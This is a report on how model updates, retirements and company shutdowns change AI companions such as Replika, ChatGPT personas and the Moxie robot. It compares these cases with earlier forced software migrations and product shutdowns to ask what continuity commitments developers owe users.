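# Model updates that change AI companions, and what forced software migrations teach about continuity commitments

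## What an AI companion consists of and how an update changes it

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. It usually runs on the maker's servers, and the maker keeps changing it after the relationship has begun. The maker may replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions, tighten a filter or close the service. The user may then find that the companion has the same name but talks in an unfamiliar way, or that it is no longer available.

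For decades, makers of software and devices have put customers through comparable changes by ending support for products still in daily use and by imposing forced migrations, which are moves to another version, product or platform that customers could not decline. Which of those lessons apply to AI companions, and what they imply developers owe users, depends on what a companion consists of, because "the model changed" can mean half a dozen different things, some of them much easier to undo than others.

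### Companion apps and general assistants

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "AI companion" for products designed for companionship, such as Replika and Character.AI. People also form attachments to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which have other main purposes. A definition that includes both suits this report better, because users of either kind have something to lose when a model changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research into Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT after major updates, in which users of both wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else".

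The distinction still affects what a provider can be expected to know. The maker of a dedicated companion app supplies the character and knows that customers came for it. On a general assistant, the user builds a companion from parts that also serve programmers and office workers, and the provider may change those parts for reasons unrelated to companionship.

The number of people who do this depends heavily on the definition. The most widely circulated figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to a language model for at least one of seven personal purposes in the previous six months. One of those purposes was entertainment, which 66% of this group used AI for. Only 20% of the group turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly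 5% and 2% of online adults. In the same group, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters.

A narrower survey question produced lower figures. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 10% say they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% say they use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support this way, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The 4% is close to the 5% who turn to AI when lonely, so the two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest.

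Most of these people probably use a general assistant for this. In the Elon survey, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, although the question did not identify which chatbot was the confidant. The dedicated apps still have many users. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) ("When an AI companion company dies") that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026.

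### The layers, one at a time

Suppose a user, Carla, has talked most evenings for a year with a companion she calls Wendell. Tonight she types that her sister has stopped answering her calls. Fabes and colleagues explain that each reply starts from scratch. Software first gathers text, called the context, which includes a description of Wendell, some notes about Carla, the recent messages and the new one. A language model then extends that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Her next message starts the same process again with a slightly longer context.

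The model weights are the bottom layer of the stack. They are a file of learned numbers that, with the code that runs it, determines how the model responds. Developers set these numbers in two stages. They first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it a broad range of plausible replies, then use human judgments to fine-tune it toward replies that people rate highly. Talking to Carla does not change the weights, which she shares with every other customer on the same model. (A provider could train a small set of extra weights for each user, but this remains rare.) If the provider replaced only the weights, Wendell would keep its name, its past and its notes about the sister, but Carla would notice a change in its voice, such as different jokes, longer or shorter sentences, or more or less readiness to agree with her. After ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August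 2025, participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, felt that their companions had lost autonomy, almost as if the company were "silencing" them.

The next layer is plain-text instructions that the software puts in front of Carla's words before they reach the model. They include a system prompt with the provider's general rules and a character description that makes Wendell, say, a dry-witted retired bookbinder from Leeds. Wendell's age, gender and looks exist only as sentences in that description. On a general assistant, the user often writes the description. In the Elon survey, 28% of the group had given their bot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality. Other users never write a description, and some participants in *Large Language Lovers* described a persona that had grown out of long interaction.

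An edit to this layer alone could be obvious, as it would be if Wendell now said he came from Lisbon, or hard to pinpoint. According to Fabes and colleagues, instructions to be terse, to stop naming the user's feelings and to stop validating them are enough to make people experience a system as cold. Carla would get brisk, sensible advice about her sister and might well conclude that Wendell had lost interest in her.

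A companion also depends on memory. The model retains nothing between requests, so the provider has to store Carla's history and feed it back in, often in a much shorter form. In an experiment, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to merge its previous notes on a user with the latest dialogue and keep the result within 20 sentences. Under a scheme like that, a year of evening conversations comes to about a page. If the provider erased that page and changed nothing else, Wendell would sound as dry as ever but would ask Carla whether she had any brothers or sisters. A change to the rules for note-taking would be subtler, and Wendell might forget her sister but still remember her job.

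Fabes and colleagues argue that, on the machine's side, the relationship consists almost entirely of stored history. They imagine a user who opens a second session with the same model and the same character but none of the history, and they predict that the two will feel like different companions. They did not test this on users, and it fits poorly with the reaction to GPT-5, when people spoke of loss even though it was the model that changed. Voice and memory both seem to matter, but nobody has measured their relative importance.

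A router often sits between the app and the models and decides which model handles each message. Replika describes its system as a combination of in-house language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue, so a single companion's replies can come from several sources. If a new routing rule sent Carla's messages about her sister to a different model, Wendell would sound familiar in small talk, flat and formal for a few messages once she brought up her sister, and then familiar again.

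Similar complaints are common. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, model updates and loss account for 16.73% of discussions, and 22.22% of the discussions about models describe a personality that drifts while the version stays the same. The cause can't be determined from the posts. Routing could explain some of the drift, but so could altered memory notes, randomness in the model's choice of words, or the user's mood that day. Users may not be imagining the drift, since according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, changes to routers, safety classifiers and sampling occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour even when the weights are fixed.

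Safety filters are separate checks on the user's message or the model's draft, and they can block or replace either one. If only the filter became stricter, Wendell would sound like itself until the conversation reached a forbidden subject, when Carla would get a refusal or a stock sentence. Replika's maker did something close to this in February 2023, when it changed its filters to stop sexual role-play. Motherboard reported a month later that anyone with an account from before 1 February could go back to the earlier version. People with companions often interpret such interruptions as someone else breaking in. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about losing companions, quotes a user who complained of the bot "slipping my ai partners out of character".

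The last layer is the app itself, which supplies the speaking voice, the picture, the notifications and the account. It also makes the companion seem to take initiative. Wendell writes first to ask Carla how she slept because a scheduler outside the model prompts it for a check-in at a set time. If the provider removed the scheduler, Wendell would never write first, though it would be as warm as before when Carla did. Some changes at this level hardly affect the companion. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster for developers in February 2026 with its weights unchanged, and a user of a companion on that model would have noticed quicker replies. But if Carla's account were closed, she would lose Wendell even if every other layer remained intact on a server.

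If Wendell seems colder, she can't tell whether the cause is new weights, an added line in the system prompt or a different route for emotional messages. The provider's options depend heavily on the cause. The provider can restore a deleted sentence or loosen a filter in an afternoon, but it can restore the old voice only as long as it keeps the old weights and is willing to run them.

### Why a chat log does not preserve the companion

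Suppose Carla exports every message she and Wendell exchanged. She now has a record of particular replies to particular messages, but not the model's weights, which contain the general rule for turning any text into a reply. Each reply is one draw from a probability distribution, P(reply | context, weights). The log contains thousands of draws but not the distribution, so Carla cannot use it to determine what the old model would have written tonight about the sister. 爱范儿 likewise argues that a log can prove what a character said in the past but cannot preserve how the character will answer next.

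The log is usually incomplete even as a record of the inputs. It contains the visible messages but normally omits the provider's instructions, the notes the software inserted on a given evening, and the name of the model the router picked.

Carla can still paste the log into a different model, which can pick up the pet names, shared jokes and facts about the sister and imitate the style around them. But where the log doesn't determine the reply, as is mostly the case in a fresh conversation, the new model follows its own tendencies. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot app, withdrew its user-made characters in July 2026. According to 爱范儿, users who rebuilt them on other platforms found that the voice, way of reasoning and memory had all changed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote one Reddit user who managed to "partially 'reincarnate'" a companion on Google's Gemini, and another who kept reloading archives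 of conversations and letters and each time watched the companion "glitch, and die again". These individual reports don't show how often a transfer satisfies users.

The value of a log therefore depends on what else survives. If the old weights and instructions were still available, Carla could load the log and continue roughly where she stopped, subject to randomness in the model's replies and the limit on how much text it accepts at once. Without them, the log is mainly a record she can reread.

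### The terms for changes and endings

Most of the vocabulary comes from documentation for developers, whose software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). Companies use the terms differently. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, while requests to a "retired" model fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "deprecation" for the whole process and calls the end of access a "sunset" or "shut down". The definitions below follow Anthropic's usage, which distinguishes the warning from the loss of access.

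| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Any change by the provider to the model, its instructions, memory, routing or filters that can alter the companion's behaviour | Replika's filter change of February 2023 |
| Snapshot | A dated, fixed version of a model | `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 |
| Alias | A name whose underlying version the provider can change | `chat-latest`, which OpenAI pointed to a newer model on 6 August 2026 |
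| Version pinning | Letting a user or developer stay on one fixed version while newer ones appear | A developer who requests `claude-sonnet-4-6` gets the same weights for as long as Anthropic offers that name |
| Deprecation | The notice that a provider will withdraw a model | On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would go on 22 January 2027 |
| Retirement | The withdrawal itself | Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 |
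| End of life | The point at which a maker stops supporting or running a product | OpenAI set 24 September 2026 as the last day of its Videos API and named no replacement |

A model's name may not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates from its model names with that generation.

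Pinning is also mainly an option for developers. If a small company built Wendell on someone else's model, that company chooses which version Carla gets and receives the model provider's deprecation notice. Carla learns of a retirement only if the company tells her.

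## What forced upgrades and ended support cost users of software and devices

Like Carla, buyers of ordinary software and devices have often had to rely on the maker to tell them what was about to change. An update may remove a function they used every day, or rearrange the screen so that a familiar task takes twice as long. The maker may lose files they had stored with it, or shut down a server their device can't work without. Researchers have studied some of these losses in experiments and interviews. For the rest, the main evidence comes from a few products whose changes or shutdowns went badly enough to make the news.

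### Switching costs and status quo bias

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses or has to spend when moving from one product or provider to another. Marketing researchers divide these costs into three types: procedural, financial and relational. Procedural costs are time and effort, such as the hours it takes to learn new menus. Financial costs are losses a customer can put a sum on, such as a set-up fee. Relational costs are the discomfort of breaking a bond with a company, its staff or its brand, and of losing the part of one's identity that went with it. A photographer who changes editing programs after ten years may face all three if she has to relearn shortcuts, buy her plug-ins again and leave a users' forum where people knew her work.

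Relational switching costs seem to matter most. Blut, Frennea and colleagues combined 233 effects from more than 133,000 customers in *How procedural, financial and relational switching costs affect customer satisfaction, repurchase intentions*, and found that relational costs had the strongest association with both the intention to buy again and actual repeat purchases. This association does not prove that the bond makes customers stay, since people may also grow fond of whatever they keep buying. The result is still striking for products like banking or phone service, where the bond is presumably much weaker than the one between Carla and Wendell.

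Research of this kind usually treats switching costs as a reason to stay. In a forced migration, the maker decides on the move and the customer bears those costs anyway. The photographer could have kept the program she had used for ten years, even if a better one existed, but if the maker withdraws it, she has to relearn the shortcuts whether or not the new one is better. High switching costs also weaken her position in any dispute, because the maker knows she can't easily leave. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, cites Engels's 2016 argument that people who cannot take their data elsewhere have less bargaining power when an online platform changes its prices or service.

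People may also prefer the version they have simply because they have it, a tendency called status quo bias. According to *Examining the use of status quo bias perspective in IS research*, Kim and Kankanhalli brought the idea into research on why people resist new computer systems. The term is easy to misapply to someone who refuses a new version because she would need two weeks to relearn it. She has weighed that effort against the benefits, and she may well be right. She would be showing status quo bias if she preferred the old system even though the new one would serve her better with the relearning included.

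Most of the research does not isolate that remainder. According to the same critique, scholars who adopted the status quo bias perspective focused mainly on rational costs and benefits, so much of their work on the bias is evidence about switching costs. A maker who expects complaints to fade because users are "just attached to the old one" is therefore relying on something that few of these studies measured.

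### Experiments on added and removed functions

Fleischmann, Grupp and colleagues (2015), in *Gains and Losses in Functionality*, tested what happens when an update removes a function. They had 178 people, mostly students at a German university, read a story about Tom, a student who spends eight weeks writing a term paper in English with a fictional word processor called xText. English is not Tom's first language, so a spelling and grammar checker helps him. In one version, Tom has the checker throughout. In another, an automatic update adds it after four weeks. In a third, an update removes it after four weeks because the maker's licence has run out. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Tom was to keep using xText for later papers.

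| Version of the story | Rating by novices | Rating by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tom has the checker throughout | 4.44 | 4.77 |
| An update adds it halfway | 5.24 | 4.31 |
| An update removes it halfway | 3.21 | 2.88 |

The removal cut the rating by 1.23 points among novices, who knew little about word processors, and by 1.89 among experts, who knew more. Novices also preferred a checker added later to one that Tom had from the start, although the later one gave him less help overall. Experts slightly preferred the checker he had from the start, perhaps because they suspected the maker of holding the function back in the other case.

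Fleischmann and colleagues found that novices reacted more to losing the checker (1.23 points) than to gaining it (0.80) and took this as a sign of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. But they measured both changes against a Tom who had the checker all along. That baseline works for the loss, but the gain should be measured against a Tom who never had a checker, and no version of the story included one. This problem doesn't affect the drop after a removal, which is large in both groups. That drop, though, reflects what readers predicted for an invented student rather than what people did with their own software.

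Members of the same group also ran a laboratory experiment with working software, *Software Updates and Update-Effect in IS Continuance* (2016). They gave 132 people 20 minutes to format a text in a word processor that started with one formatting function. One group received no updates. A second got three more functions in one update after ten minutes, and a third got the same functions one at a time, at five, ten and fifteen minutes. Two further groups saw pop-ups announcing better stability, a closed security gap and higher speed, either together or one by one, but the program did not actually change.

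Participants' average intention to keep using the program, again out of 7, was 5.26 with no update, 5.88 when the functions were bundled and 6.40 when they were spread out. With the announced fixes, the averages were 5.14 when bundled and 5.80 when spread out, and neither differed significantly from the average with no update. One participant complained, "They interrupted my work and only security issues were fixed."

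The researchers concluded that new functions make people want to keep using the software and that fixes do not. The first claim is well supported for the spread-out functions. The second is weaker, because the spread-out fixes scored only 0.08 points below the bundled functions, yet the researchers counted the bundled functions as having an effect and the fixes as having none. Groups of 26 or 27 people are too small to settle such a small difference. *Keeping Software Users on Board* (Amirpur, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2015) reported an earlier experiment in which users' intention to continue fell once the number of updates in a given period passed a tipping point.

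A typical companion update adds some things and removes others in one step, unlike the story about Tom or the formatting task. For example, a new model may reason better but joke less. Someone who values the jokes would experience that as a removal, even if the provider announced it as an upgrade.

### What users do after a bad update

Users who can refuse updates sometimes do so for years after one bad experience. *Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) reports interviews of about an hour each with 37 graduate students at Michigan State University who used Windows 7 and had no technical background. The interviewers described imagined situations, such as a browser asking for a restart in the middle of a task, to prompt stories about real updates.

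Many of the stories were about iTunes, Apple's music player. Version 11 removed the navigation bar that had always been on the left of the screen, and people who weren't expecting the change were upset to find their things gone. One woman could no longer manage her old iPod after an update, and she refused every later iTunes update because she was "mad at them". Others searched technology blogs before installing anything, or ignored the prompts.

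None of these interviewees realized they were making a decision about security, because they thought of iTunes as a music player. iTunes could display web pages as part of its shop, which exposed it to attack, and Apple had fixed 163 vulnerabilities in version 10.7 alone. Someone still on version 10.6 who clicked a malicious link could have let an attacker install any software on the computer.

Vaniea and colleagues describe updates as "user cumulative", meaning that someone who rejects one update to a program will often reject later ones too, whatever they contain. They suggest separating security fixes from changes to functions and appearance, but doubt that this would be enough, since most users can't tell the two apart and have learned to distrust both. Their 37 interviews can't show how common the pattern is, but they do show how a change to a menu can lead someone to reject later updates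 and leave a security hole open.

Even users with firm views about updates may not act on them. Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014), in *Out of the Loop*, compared what 37 Windows 7 users believed and wanted with logs from their computers. They found that 28 misunderstood what their machine was doing, and more than half were unable to carry out their own intentions. A setting that lets people postpone or decline a change is therefore less useful than it appears if they don't know how they have set it.

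Carla has no such setting. After a bad update she can complain or leave, but she can't stay on last month's version as an iTunes user could.

### Revolv, Sonos, Windows 10 and MySpace

The Revolv hub was a $299 box that controlled lights, locks, thermostats and speakers from a single phone app. It went on sale in about September 2013, with a "lifetime subscription" according to *FTC's Revolv investigation*. The hub depended on software running on the company's own servers. Nest, a home-device maker owned by Google, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May, and TechRadar's *Nest is turning this smart home hub into an expensive paperweight* reported that Nest would also delete all the data.

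Nest gave 75 days' notice through the app and the Revolv website. The notice drew little outside attention until 4 April, when Arlo Gilbert, a customer who ran his lights and a music system through the hub, published an angry essay that newspapers picked up. Pressman (2016) reported in *Nest's Meager Response To Revolv Users Falls Short* that Nest then spoke of compensation "on a case-by-case basis". Within a couple of weeks, it was offering full refunds.

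The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated the shutdown. In its closing letter to Nest, the FTC (2016) gave the shutdown date as 19 June, a month later than announced. Its staff had been concerned that customers would not expect the seller to make a hub unusable and could not reasonably avoid the harm. They closed the case without deciding whether Nest had broken the law, citing the refunds and the small number of hubs sold. Gilbert owned his hub but had no control over the part that made it work. The refund covered the purchase price, but anyone who had spent evenings setting the hub to dim the lights at certain times had to do that again with another product.

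In May 2024 Sonos replaced the phone app for wireless speakers it was still selling with a rebuilt one that lacked functions people relied on, such as sleep timers and full control of the song queue. Customers asked for the old app back, and Patrick Spence, then the chief executive, said the company had hoped to release it again. In August he explained that Sonos had also changed the software on its speakers and servers since May. After testing the old app with this newer software, the company concluded that bringing it back would make the problems worse. It restored the missing functions in stages instead.

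That is the company's own account, and running two apps would also have cost it money, but the technical point is plausible. An old version works only with the systems it was built for, and it becomes harder to restore with every week that those systems change. A provider that keeps a companion's old weights but rewrites the memory system, the router and the filters could have the same problem.

Microsoft gave much better notice with Windows 10. It ended free support on 14 October 2025, a date it had published years ahead, and the computers kept working afterwards, but without new security fixes. The notice was little help to owners whose computers did not meet the hardware requirements of Windows 11, since they could not upgrade without buying a new one. Microsoft offered consumers another year of security updates for $30, or free if they synced their settings to a Microsoft account or redeemed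 reward points. The extension included security fixes but no new features, which is close to the separation of the two that Vaniea and colleagues had recommended. Households could also compare the price of waiting another year with the price of a new computer.

MySpace, once the largest social network, lost its users' work while the service was still running. In 2019 it acknowledged that it might have lost photos, videos and audio files uploaded more than three years earlier when it moved them between servers. Press reports put the loss at some 50 million songs by 14 million artists. Musicians who had used the site as their only archive lost their recordings as well as their web pages. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, later published nearly half a million songs that researchers had happened to copy years before, about 1% of the estimated loss.

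Only copies made beforehand and kept elsewhere could have saved the rest. A rule requiring advance notice would not have helped, because MySpace had not planned the deletion and the site stayed open. People tend to think about exporting their files when a service announces that it is closing, which would have been too late for these musicians.

### How rarely makers state a support period

After Revolv, the FTC encouraged makers to consider how support would end before they sold a product. In a July 2016 post for businesses, the FTC (2016) asked them whether they were selling a device, a service or both, and whether a reasonable customer would expect the product to have an "expiration date".

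The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) examined whether the makers of 184 connected products in 64 categories, from hearing aids to robot lawnmowers, told customers how long they would supply software updates. Staff allowed themselves three minutes to find this information on each product's page, then three minutes with a Google search.

Researchers found no support period or end date on 163 of the 184 product pages, or 88.6%. A Google search failed to turn up the information for 124 products, or 67.4%. A shopper who spent six minutes trying both methods would have found nothing for 120 products. For 30 products, the information was on the maker's website but not on the product page.

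Some of the answers they did find were of little use. A few makers promised "lifetime technical support" or "continuous software updates" without saying whose lifetime they meant or when the updates would end. One maker promised lifetime support on the product page for a device whose security updates had stopped in 2021, according to another page on its site. For another product, Google's AI-written summary gave the battery life of three to six months as the support period.

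The staff took their sample largely from lists of recommended and tested products, so it is weak evidence about obscure brands, which may be worse. They also left out manuals, warranties and terms of service that a page linked to, and some of those may have contained a date. The 88.6% therefore measures what an ordinary shopper would see, rather than how many makers have a support policy. That is the right measure if the aim is to let people compare products before they pay.

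### Why developers get warnings that consumers often do not

Software developers expect better treatment, at least in principle. The accepted practice is to deprecate part of an API before removing it. Suppose a weather service wants to replace the interface that supplies forecasts to a gardening app. It marks the old interface as deprecated in its documentation, names the replacement, sets a removal date and emails the developers who use it, but keeps the old interface running in the meantime. The gardening app's developer rewrites the code, runs both versions side by side for a few weeks to check that they agree, and switches over before the old interface is shut down.

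Wu traces this advice through the software engineering literature. Yasmin and colleagues argued in 2020 that a "deprecated–removed" sequence, with timely warnings and information about alternatives, reduces the damage to downstream applications. In 2018, Brito and colleagues had stressed the value of messages that tell developers what to use instead. The period when the old and new versions overlap may be the most useful part, because developers can still compare the two to find out what has changed.

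Consumers often get neither the warning nor the overlap that developers get, even though a service with user accounts usually has everyone's email address. A likely explanation is that the company needs developers to do part of the migration. If the weather service changed its interface overnight, the gardening app would crash, its customers would complain, and the developer might switch to another service. With a consumer product, the maker can carry out the whole move itself. The app still opens the next morning, so the migration looks complete to the maker.

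This reasoning fails for companions, because a reply can arrive on time and still be in the wrong voice. Notice periods nevertheless follow the old pattern. In November 2026, Anthropic gave developers 60 days' notice before the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5. Wu reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The comparison is rough because it covers only two companies and two models, but the ChatGPT users, who had no technical means of preparing, got the shorter warning.

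### The lessons as testable claims

People who get early, direct notice of a change, along with a named alternative, probably lose less than people who hear late. The evidence for this comes from cases and engineers' advice, and none of the experiments above varied the length of notice. A provider could test it by giving randomly chosen users either two weeks' or three months' notice of the same change, then comparing how many saved their data, moved elsewhere or asked for help. The results might differ for AI companions, because someone like Carla could use the three months to prepare, as a smart hub's owner would, but might also spend them dreading the change.

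**Choice.** If a maker keeps the old version available beside the new one, more users should stay, and they should be more willing to accept later fixes. Experiments support only the claim that removing a function lowers people's stated intention to continue using a product. The evidence that a bad update leads people to refuse later ones comes from interviews, and none of these researchers tested whether offering participants the old version back repaired the damage. The Sonos case suggests that the maker must also preserve the surrounding system from the start, which a trial could check.

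An exported copy of their data should limit what users lose when a service fails or closes, though the evidence for this is only the MySpace case and common sense. For a song, a copy is probably enough, because any player can play it. Exported Revolv routines would have been useful only with another hub that could read them, and a companion's chat log is more like those routines than like a song. An export can be tested by asking people to resume what they were doing in a different product, using only the exported file, and counting how many succeed.

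**Stated support periods.** Buyers who see how long a maker will support a product will probably choose differently from buyers who don't. The FTC staff counted how often this information was missing, but that count doesn't show what effect providing it would have. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing shoppers the same device with two years of support, seven years, or no stated period, and recording how much they would pay. Finding out whether makers keep to the stated dates would take years of comparing promised dates with actual ones.

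## When the discontinued product was a companion or a community

A refund settled most of what Nest owed Revolv's customers, because another company's hub could control their lights. A refund would do much less for a child whose robot has stopped talking, or for friends who met every night in an online world that has closed. These people lost a relationship as well as a tool, so their cases are the closest precedents for Carla and Wendell.

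### Aibo and Jibo

Sony began selling Aibo, a robot dog, in 1999. It stopped making the dogs in 2006, after selling about 150,000, but continued to repair them until 2014. Aibo's software ran inside the dog, so the dogs kept working when support ended, but spare parts were hard to get. A-Fun, a small Japanese company that employed former Sony engineers, took over the repairs, using parts from dogs that other owners had given up. A Buddhist temple in Chiba prefecture had held funerals for about 800 of these donor dogs by 2018. An ageing Aibo declined slowly, much as a pet does, and its owner could have it repaired by someone other than Sony.

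Owners of Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, had no such option because the robot relied on remote servers. *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019) reports that the company raised $73 million in venture capital before SQN Venture Partners, an investment firm, acquired its assets in late 2018. In March 2019, an update made the robot tell owners that its servers would be turned off "soon" and that their interactions with it would then be limited.

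The message gave no date. SQN had kept the servers running, but they had begun to malfunction. Jibo's management did not appear to have spoken to owners about the situation for more than six months, according to Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*. The Verge Today reported that nearly three months after the farewell, the robot still worked more or less as before and owners had heard nothing further. A notice without a date can make people dread the shutdown, but they can't plan for it or tell which conversation will be the last.

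### The Moxie shutdown

Moxie was a small blue robot with an animated face, made for children aged five to ten. The American start-up Embodied released it in 2020, and it later cost $799. It held open-ended conversations using a cloud-based language model. Embodied said on its website that children with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or anxiety could benefit from it, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*.

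In late 2024 an investor withdrew from a funding round and Embodied announced that it was closing. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company told parents that their children's Moxie robots would probably stop working "within days", but that it didn't know the exact date. It offered no refunds, though it said it would try to prioritise recent buyers if someone bought the company or its assets. Families still paying in instalments would have to contact their lender about the payments. Embodied also pointed out that its terms of service allowed it to stop the service without warning, and described the announcement as a courtesy. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children.

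Parents posted videos of tearful goodbyes. One woman, quoted in Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie replied that it liked the idea because "that way we can keep chatting", although the shutdown would make that impossible.

Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's public communications and users' online reactions. They found that the company missed opportunities to prepare people for their last interactions with the robot and to support them through the process. Parents had to comfort their child, work out the technology and explain the news on their own. The researchers observe that makers of social robots often design the first meeting with great care but give far less attention to the ending. They recommend "offboarding", a planned final period that helps users detach from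 the robot in a healthy way.

The study is good evidence of what Embodied did and failed to do. It is weaker evidence about Moxie families in general, because people who post about a shutdown are probably more upset than those who don't, and the researchers did not follow any children afterwards. Nobody has yet tried their offboarding design on a real shutdown, but one experiment supports part of it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended than when it stopped suddenly, and that the warning helped strongly attached users most. This is some evidence against the worry that notice only prolongs the dread, though the end of an interaction in an experiment is a much smaller loss than the end of a companionship after a year of evenings together.

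Offboarding also costs money, and Embodied had run out. A company in that position can carry out a plan only if it funded the plan earlier. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could require makers to arrange insurance, an escrow fund or a documented transition plan before selling a companion robot.

### What OpenMoxie preserved

Embodied's closing FAQ said that nobody could replicate Moxie's functions without the cloud, but within weeks the company released software that replicated many of them. The *OpenMoxie Release* told owners that a home computer could take over from the company's servers, which would close by 30 January 2025. Owners first had to install a particular update on the robot. Embodied had no staff left to help them and referred questions to a Reddit group.

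The setup instructions in DeSciL's copy of *OpenMoxie* require a computer on the robot's wireless network, Docker (a program that runs packaged software), and a paid OpenAI account. A parent who could manage this got back a robot that moved, talked and led many of its old activities. Yang and colleagues regard the release as damage control, because the technical barrier was high and the notice came late.

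Another company, Moxie Robots, founded in 2025, says it has since acquired the rights to Moxie and is gradually reactivating existing robots for subscribers.

| Part of the companion | OpenMoxie | Moxie Robots' service |
|---|---|---|
| Robot body | Kept, if the owner installed the update in time | Kept, except for about 5% of robots that missed a 2022 update |
| Activities | Daily missions, reading and exercise kept; some newer modules missing | A new set, including stories, meditation and video calls |
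| Conversation | A simple chat service that uses OpenAI's models | The new company's own system |
| Memory of the child | No procedure for bringing in old conversations | None: Moxie "will NOT remember your child" |
| Running cost | OpenAI's usage charges | $39 a month, or less per month on longer plans |

Both routes provide technical continuity, meaning that the product still works. Relational continuity, meaning that the user keeps the same companion, requires more. For most families, it probably included the robot's memory of their child. A seven-year-old who had told Moxie about a bully at school would find that the robot no longer had any memory of it. Families using OpenMoxie also still depended on a company's servers for conversation, now those of OpenAI, which retires models on its own schedule.

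Embodied had promised to delete all personal data when it dissolved, unless a buyer took over the data along with the company. Moxie Robots says it received no personal data. The case for deletion is strong, because few parents would want a stranger to buy a record of what their child had confided to a robot. But deletion also removes what the robot knew about the child. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, describes this conflict between keeping and deleting data as present throughout such a robot's life and explicit at the end. Embodied could have eased the conflict by giving each family a copy before deleting its own. Moxie Robots' app now has an export function.

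### Players and fans who moved together

The online part of *Uru*, an adventure game by Cyan Worlds, closed in February 2004 while still in a trial phase. In *Communities of Play* (2009), the game designer and researcher Celia Pearce studied what the players did next. Some went to Second Life, but she concentrated on a group called The Gathering of Uru, several hundred of whom moved to There.com, an online world run by another company. They called themselves refugees, kept the group's name, leaders and ways of playing, and built copies of objects and places they remembered from *Uru*.

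The players could not bring *Uru*'s original landscapes, or the story Cyan had been telling through them, to There.com. Some There.com residents resented the sudden crowd. There.com closed in 2010, although it later reopened. The group survived the loss of *Uru* because its members could find one another elsewhere and each remembered some of what they had done together.

*Faunasphere* was closer to an AI companion, because its players looked after their own animals. Big Fish Games opened it in 2009 as an online world where people raised and bred imaginary creatures, and closed it in 2011. Mia Consalvo and Jason Begy's *Players and Their Pets* (2015) follows its players from the trial phase to the closure. Players could stay in touch with their neighbours through a forum or try another game together, but they couldn't take the animals they had bred over many months, which existed only on Big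 Fish's servers and couldn't have run in any other game.

Media fans, who write stories and make art based on existing books, films and series, have moved more often than either group. Casey Fiesler and Brianna Dym examined three decades of these moves in *Moving Across Lands* (2020), using 28 interviews and 1,886 survey responses. Fans went from Usenet to LiveJournal to Tumblr, usually because of a mix of new rules, poor design and friends who had already left. They also built their own site, Archive of Our Own. Stories and pictures are ordinary files that an author can post again, so fans could carry much more with them than *Faunasphere*'s players could. Even so, groups split when members chose different destinations, and work disappeared when its author didn't repost it.

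### Old School RuneScape and World of Warcraft Classic

*Uru*'s players could eventually return because its online world reopened in 2007 and again in 2010, the second time as a free game run by Cyan. Two much larger online games had never closed, but their players got old versions back because the makers still had them and decided they were worth running.

In November 2012 Jagex, the maker of *RuneScape*, replaced the game's combat system. Many long-time players hated the new one, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The following February Jagex announced that it had a complete backup from August 2007 and asked subscribers whether it should run that version as a separate game. The number of votes would decide how large a team the old game got and whether it would cost extra. Almost 450,000 people voted, and *Old School RuneScape* opened that month. Everyone had to start with a new character,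 so players got the old game back without what they had earned in it.

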